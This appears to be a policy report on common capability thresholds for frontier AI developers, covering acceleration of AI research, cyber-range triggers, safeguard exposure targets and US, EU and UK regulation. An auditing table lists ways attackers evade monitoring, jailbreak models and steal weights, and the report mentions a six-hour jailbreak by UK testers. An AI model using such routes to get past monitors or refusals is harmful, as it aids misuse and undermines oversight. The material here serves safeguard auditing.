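Researchers would first draw up a taxonomy of the skills that make up each dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum could help developers reach a preliminary consensus on it. A standards body such as ISO, or NIST in the United States, would then turn the taxonomy into a formal standard, which developers would refer to in their policies. Developers would also commit to making safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, at set stages of development. They would use what they learned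 from those arguments to update their policies.

The proposal responds to complaints that current thresholds are vague and hard for outsiders to verify. For example, reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Pistillo cites British government advice that thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree whether a model had crossed one.

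For an attack on a company network, the list of skills might include getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. Testers could measure each skill separately and see a model getting close to a full attack before it could combine them. Research cited by Anterola and colleagues suggests that in The Last Ones, models get stuck mainly on moving between machines and taking data out, so improvement in those skills would be a more useful warning than improvement at getting in.

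However, developers cannot tell from a list of skills alone when to act. Suppose an attack has three stages and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, given success at the earlier stages. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 12.5%. Mastering one stage completely would raise that to 25%, but reaching 80% at all three would raise it to 51%. A rule triggered by mastery of any single skill would apply in the first case but not in the second, more dangerous one. Developers would therefore have to agree on how to combine the scores as well as on what to measure, and they would have to justify the combined cut-off using one of the other methods.

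Standards bodies also work by consensus, which takes time. A taxonomy of skills may still be worth having, because it lasts longer than any particular test. When models master a test of moving between machines, for example, testers can replace it without changing the standard.

### What every policy already accepts

Developers could also look for the lowest capability level at which all of their policies already require action. Suppose three developers have promised to act when a model's ability reaches 40, 60 and 70 on some common scale. All three have promised to act at 70, so they could adopt it as a common floor without giving anything up, which should make it the easiest kind of threshold to agree on.

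The drawback is that the most lenient developer sets the floor. If it raised its threshold from 70 to 90, the common floor would rise to 90. If a developer has no threshold, as with Anthropic in cyber security, there is no shared condition.

Anterola and colleagues use this method for automated AI research, where all three main developers have a threshold for the speed of progress. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, measured over a year. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure.

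To compare the first two, the authors calculate how much progress each implies beyond the normal trend:

extra progress = (speed compared with trend − 1) × duration

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

The two thresholds therefore imply the same extra progress if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same trend. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold implies 24 months of extra progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit either.

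One proposal is to use OpenAI's version as the common floor, which a model would cross by causing AI progress to run at five or more times the trend rate for at least three months. A company that did this and then returned to the trend rate would average at least twice that rate over the year, which would also meet Anthropic's threshold. But a company could meet Anthropic's threshold without crossing the floor. If its progress ran at four times the trend rate for two years, it would gain six extra years of progress and never cross the floor.

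The common floor could miss a company that has already crossed its own threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. After reading METR's report on the company, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it, and Anthropic soon announced that it had. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is roughly the company's speed compared with trend, it is far below the common floor of five, and the floor would not have required Anthropic to do anything.

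### Measuring the trend

To apply the floor, someone has to measure AI progress, choose a normal rate and decide how far a company must exceed it. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, because testers can add harder benchmarks to it as models master the old ones. For the normal rate, they fit a line to a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2024 or 2018 to 2024. If the period moved forward, the baseline would rise along with the acceleration, and a company that sped up gradually might never cross the floor.

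They then compare the company's newest leading model with one that came out at least three months earlier:

speed ratio = (points gained ÷ years between the models) ÷ normal points per year

In Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored about 161. They came out 134 days apart, so the gain was 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Mythos Preview did not cross the floor. To reach a ratio of five, Anthropic would have had to gain about 20 points in three months, more than it gained in the whole baseline period.

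The result depends on which dates the tester uses. The authors would prefer the date a model became available inside the company, since a developer could otherwise stay below the floor by delaying a release. Anthropic began using an early Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, and counting only up to that date raises the ratio to about 3.9, but a fair comparison would also need the date Anthropic started using Opus 4.5.

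The baseline matters even more. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, the pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's acceleration came in 2024, with the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. A baseline that covers 2024 would include part of OpenAI's acceleration but none of Anthropic's. The floor would then be harder for OpenAI to cross, even though both companies sped up about equally.

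Scores for OpenAI's models on the public version of the index show how the test might work for a second company. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, a score of 150.3 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, a score of 158.6, a gain of about 20 points a year. OpenAI would have crossed the floor only if its normal rate were about four points a year or less. Rates measured over such short periods have a large margin of error. Epoch's range for GPT-5 Pro is 148.9 to 152.5, and an error of two points in a three-month gain would change the annual rate by eight points.

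The index may also differ from other measures of progress. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, though other measures did show acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

As worded, the floor requires a model to have caused the acceleration, but the formula measures only speed. Anterola and colleagues suggest two checks. If models are also improving unusually fast on tests of AI research, automation is a more likely cause. If the company's computing power jumped at the same time, that may be the cause instead. The second check needs figures that companies rarely publish.

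A company can also speed up by adopting a method its rivals already have. nostalgebraist suggests this happened at Anthropic in late 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have produced the jump it had given OpenAI a year earlier. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's similar jump in 2024, when agents were much weaker.

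The authors think the cause of faster progress may not matter much, because any speedup leaves people less time to prepare for other dangers. That is a good argument for a rule about speed, but such a rule would no longer be a threshold for automated research, because a company could cross it by doubling its computing budget without automating anything. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to track how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI, which would be closer to what the companies' thresholds describe.

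The floor is also late by design, because a new model's score reflects progress made before that model existed, and the work it speeds up will show only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason for every company to accept the floor, since a company that crosses it has probably already sped up further, but this also means the floor would give little warning.

### OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration

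OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict text, has recently improved at much more than five times its earlier rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the scores that OpenAI published in November for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, and the faster rate has lasted well over three months. If the floor used loss instead of the capability index, OpenAI would have passed the floor's speed test.

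Loss broke from its trend, but Epoch's capability index and another capability measure, MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in a note published on 5 December, METR suggested this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

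The ratio is also high partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. If loss had fallen by 0.032 a year in that period instead of 0.022, the later rate would have been less than five times the earlier one. The capability index rose during those years, so its baseline doesn't have this problem.

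A given fall in loss also does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. So loss falling seven times faster does not mean that ability is growing seven times faster.

The data are also limited, because they come from one company's models, tested on a small amount of that company's own code, and only some of the 13 models came out after February. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

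Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the model it trained around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. On this account, people did most of the research, and progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim this is definitely true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

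The loss figures therefore don't show that OpenAI has crossed the proposed floor. If Epoch's index has stayed on trend, as METR's December note suggests, the company probably has not. A few more models should help to distinguish between the explanations, since the fall in loss should slow if gw is right but stay fast if AI is increasingly speeding up research.

### Setting a limit just ahead of the trend

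Developers could also project a trend forward and set a limit before the point where they expect trouble. Pachocki argues for a limit on perplexity in roughly this way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once a model's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking models to get worse. He says he does not know what the new capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

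This method can cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but where to set the limit is a guess based on the trend, and the trend has just changed. Loss would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in about eight months at the rate since February 2026, compared with four and a half years at the earlier rate. The same limit could therefore be months or years away, depending on which explanation of the acceleration is right.

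Models could also still improve a lot under a limit on loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when the loss of their base models stays the same, open reasoning models improve on Epoch's index about 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, capping loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

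Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Developers would have to agree on how long to wait and on what counts as advancing the frontier, but not on a cut-off for dangerous ability. But the wait would be the same for a slightly better model as for a much more dangerous one, unless developers also agreed on a way to tell them apart.

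## Who could make a common threshold binding, and would it bring the same safeguards?

No American or European law in force in December 2026 sets a common capability threshold for AI developers. Existing laws hold developers to thresholds they write themselves, and voluntary agreements have not produced a common one either. A binding common threshold would also leave open how well a developer must protect a model that crosses it.

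### The same trigger, different safeguards

The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose would require stronger safeguards once a model completes all of The Last Ones, but it does not specify which safeguards. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic could both have claimed to comply, although one had released its model to the public with filters and the other had withheld its model from the public.

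Anterola and colleagues compare release conditions by *exposure*, the harm a model adds under one condition as a percentage of the harm it would add if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. Vetting users lowers exposure below 100%, while publishing the weights can raise it above 100% because nothing then limits how people use or modify the model.

Their audit target follows from their estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. If people would accept at most $1 billion:

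maximum exposure = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

For a limit of $500 million, the maximum is 0.74%. These percentages measure harm, not the number of users, so a developer could give access to half its customers and still meet the target if it kept out nearly every attacker.

The target changes a lot with the assumptions behind the harm estimate.

| Assumption | Harm added by public access, per year | Maximum exposure for a $1 billion limit |
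|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year without AI | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $500 billion (central estimate) | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |
| $500 billion, but defenders cancel all the added low-skilled crime | $18.25 billion | 5.5% |

Even the loosest of these targets requires a developer to prevent more than 90% of the added harm. Anterola and colleagues conclude that, for the most advanced models, public access exceeds the limit even with strong safeguards, and only internal use is clearly below it. Access for vetted users might also be below it, depending on how well the vetting works. A filtered public release of a model like Mythos Preview would therefore have exceeded the limit in April, while a restricted release might have met it, although the same trigger applied to both. This is only an illustration,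 because Anterola and colleagues assume the effect of each release condition.

An average also may not show which attackers get through. In their model, about $49.65 billion of the added harm comes from low-skilled attacks and $18.25 billion from more capable attackers. If vetting prevented 99% of the low-skilled harm and 90% of the rest, about $2.3 billion a year would remain. That is more than twice the limit, and nearly four-fifths of it would come from the more capable attackers.

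### What an auditor would have to measure

To check an exposure target, an auditor would have to find out how often attackers get past each of a developer's protections. Anterola and colleagues list these measurements:

| What to measure | How an attacker might get through |
|---|---|
| Errors in identity checks | Posing as a vetted professional, perhaps with a fake face or document |
| Gaps in monitoring | Wording or splitting up requests so that the monitor misses them |
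| Resistance to jailbreaks | Finding a prompt that gets round the model's refusals and filters |
| Account security | Taking over a legitimate user's account |
| Indirect access | Buying or borrowing access from an approved customer |
| Misuse by insiders | Using an employee's access |
| Security of the weights | Stealing the model and running it privately |

They warn that published figures may not exist for all of these. Existing tests also tend to measure something else. For example, UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed that skilled testers could defeat the safeguards, but not what share of real attackers would.

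The targets are so low that auditors would need large tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of false applicants pass an identity check, they would need to see 199 false applicants rejected in a row. An attacker who fails the check might still steal an account, so auditors would also have to add up the harm from every other way of gaining access.

An outside institute can run the cyber range if a developer gives it access to the model, but most of these measurements need access to the developer's internal systems. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe their floor as verifiable but not yet enforceable. To enforce it, someone would need the legal power to demand the evidence and to act when a developer's claims about its safeguards are wrong.

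### Scales for safeguards

A rule could state the required level of protection and leave the developer to decide how to reach it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write such a rule. A developer pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control, and if the risk measure reaches a set level, the control measure must reach its own set level. For example, once a model completes the cyber range, its exposure might have to stay below 1.5%. One developer could meet that limit by keeping the model for its own staff and another by vetting its customers thoroughly, and the public would be about equally safe.

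This seems better than requiring every developer to use the same filters, since their products differ and attackers adapt. But it requires developers to say how much risk they accept, which they have mostly avoided. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and developers tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since then.

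The best-known common scale covers theft of a model's weights. In 2024 the American research institute RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Google DeepMind's framework uses these levels to recommend how well to protect a model at each of its thresholds. If two developers both promise level 3, outsiders at least know that both mean to stop similar attackers. However, the scale does not cover customers who misuse a model through its ordinary interface, and it has no use once a developer has published the weights.

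UK AISI has proposed a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. In the first step, the developer states the requirements its safeguards should satisfy, so developers can use the same method while setting different standards.

### Laws that hold developers to their own thresholds

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer that sets a very high threshold does not break the law by releasing a model just below it.

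The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others says SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

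Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework, but a developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a model that another developer would have held back.

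The European Union has stronger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could impose these fines from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable.

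The AI Office sees all signatories' frameworks, so it could press a developer with unusually lenient tiers to explain or change them. Neither the Code nor SB 53 currently makes a common floor enforceable, but Anterola and colleagues think the Code, or a successor to SB 53, could eventually do so.

### Bills that would set a federal standard

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress had three serious proposals for a federal AI regulator. All three would create the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

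| Bill | Who would test models | What would govern release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence, with approval needed before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models |

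The SAFE AI Act is the most direct route to a common threshold, because it would require models to meet government-set standards. Models would undergo testing before internal use as well as public release. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, which would give them a legal basis for something like OpenAI's perplexity limits.

The bill is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, but it has just one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Models have mastered cyber ranges so quickly that a test chosen when the bill passed could be obsolete before developers had to use it.

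The power to block models would not by itself create a common threshold. Under a licensing system, officials could judge each application separately and approve one model while rejecting a similar one. To prevent that, they would have to publish the result that normally leads to refusal and explain any exception.

None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, so a federal threshold would set a minimum for states as well as developers.

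### The voluntary route

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led body to set standards for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The proposal led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on such a body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

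The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but the administration did not agree on an executive order to provide it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

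*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, says the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made. It would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need an evaluation. Those benchmarks could become a common trigger for evaluation, but the reported plan includes no common result at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back.

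Its powers are also unclear. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out how the body would enforce its standards. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and most American brokers have to belong to it by law. An AI developer could presumably leave a voluntary body if a standard became too expensive.

The White House has meanwhile made its own agreement with a wider group. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, the companies accepted deadlines to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs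 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

These standards are internal to each company, the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The agreement does include Meta, whose chief executive had opposed the standards body, and its weaker requirements seem to be why it has a broader membership.

Britain's AI Security Institute is an experienced tester with little formal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes to develop good practice with companies first, which could later inform formal standards.

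A parliamentary committee was less satisfied with this arrangement. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British oversight of AI, including that there is no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory access to models and no power to stop a dangerous one. Another gap was the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would include publishing a model's weights.

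International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

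Most of these agreements add testers or auditors but don't specify what happens after a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, argues that outside testing alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and an obligation to fix the problems found. With a common threshold, everyone could know when a check had failed, but someone would still have to make companies fix the problems.

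### Objections to a binding threshold

A common minimum could discourage developers from exceeding it. A developer that has met the legal minimum can tell customers that its model is safe enough, and one that does more may lose time to its rivals. But leaving developers to set their own standards has not led most of them to copy the best practices. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, 34%. A developer that adopted every leading practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%. A minimum based on those practices would therefore require most developers to do more, using measures that another company had already found acceptable.

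A common threshold might still lead the most careful developers to do less. They have sometimes done so even without one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revised frameworks without clear justification. A rule requiring developers to explain such changes publicly would help with or without a common threshold.

A second worry is that a law would lock in poor science, and SB 53 is already an example. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Faisal's account of Anthropic's training, that definition may exclude most of the company's 2026 Claude models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature has to pass them.

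The usual way around this is to write the procedure into law and let a technical body choose the test and the threshold. The body could then replace a cyber range as soon as models had mastered it. But whoever runs the body would have considerable power, and companies would lobby it over every revision. This approach also would not help in biology until someone has a test good enough to justify a ban.

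Binding thresholds may also favour large companies. An extra audit costs a small developer a much larger share of its revenue than a large one, and the companies that write the standards may choose tests that suit their own products. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the proposed Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. Meta and many open developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could be included later if their models were capable enough.

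New York's revenue limit exempts small companies from the rules and spares them the cost, but it is imperfect because a company below the limit could publish the weights of a model as capable as a large company's. It would be safer to base the exemption on the model's scores on cheap tests, as METR's template for smaller developers does. Small developers and independent scientists could also have seats on the body that chooses the tests.

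These objections have to be weighed against the incentives that separate thresholds create. Under SB 53, it would be fairly easy to fine a developer that wrote OpenAI's 31% virology trigger into its framework and then ignored it, but much harder to fine one that wrote only that it "may consider" more safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found wording of this kind in most frameworks, including for important decisions such as pausing development. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, and a common threshold would remove much of the advantage of doing so.

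National law also has limited reach. A government can stop companies in its jurisdiction from releasing a model, and it may be able to restrict foreign companies that sell services there. It cannot easily stop a developer abroad from publishing weights, or recall the copies afterwards. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models, but testing would not oblige any of them to withhold a model. Three of the five open models that score far above OpenAI's trigger on the virology test come from Chinese developers, and an American threshold alone would probably not have kept their weights private.
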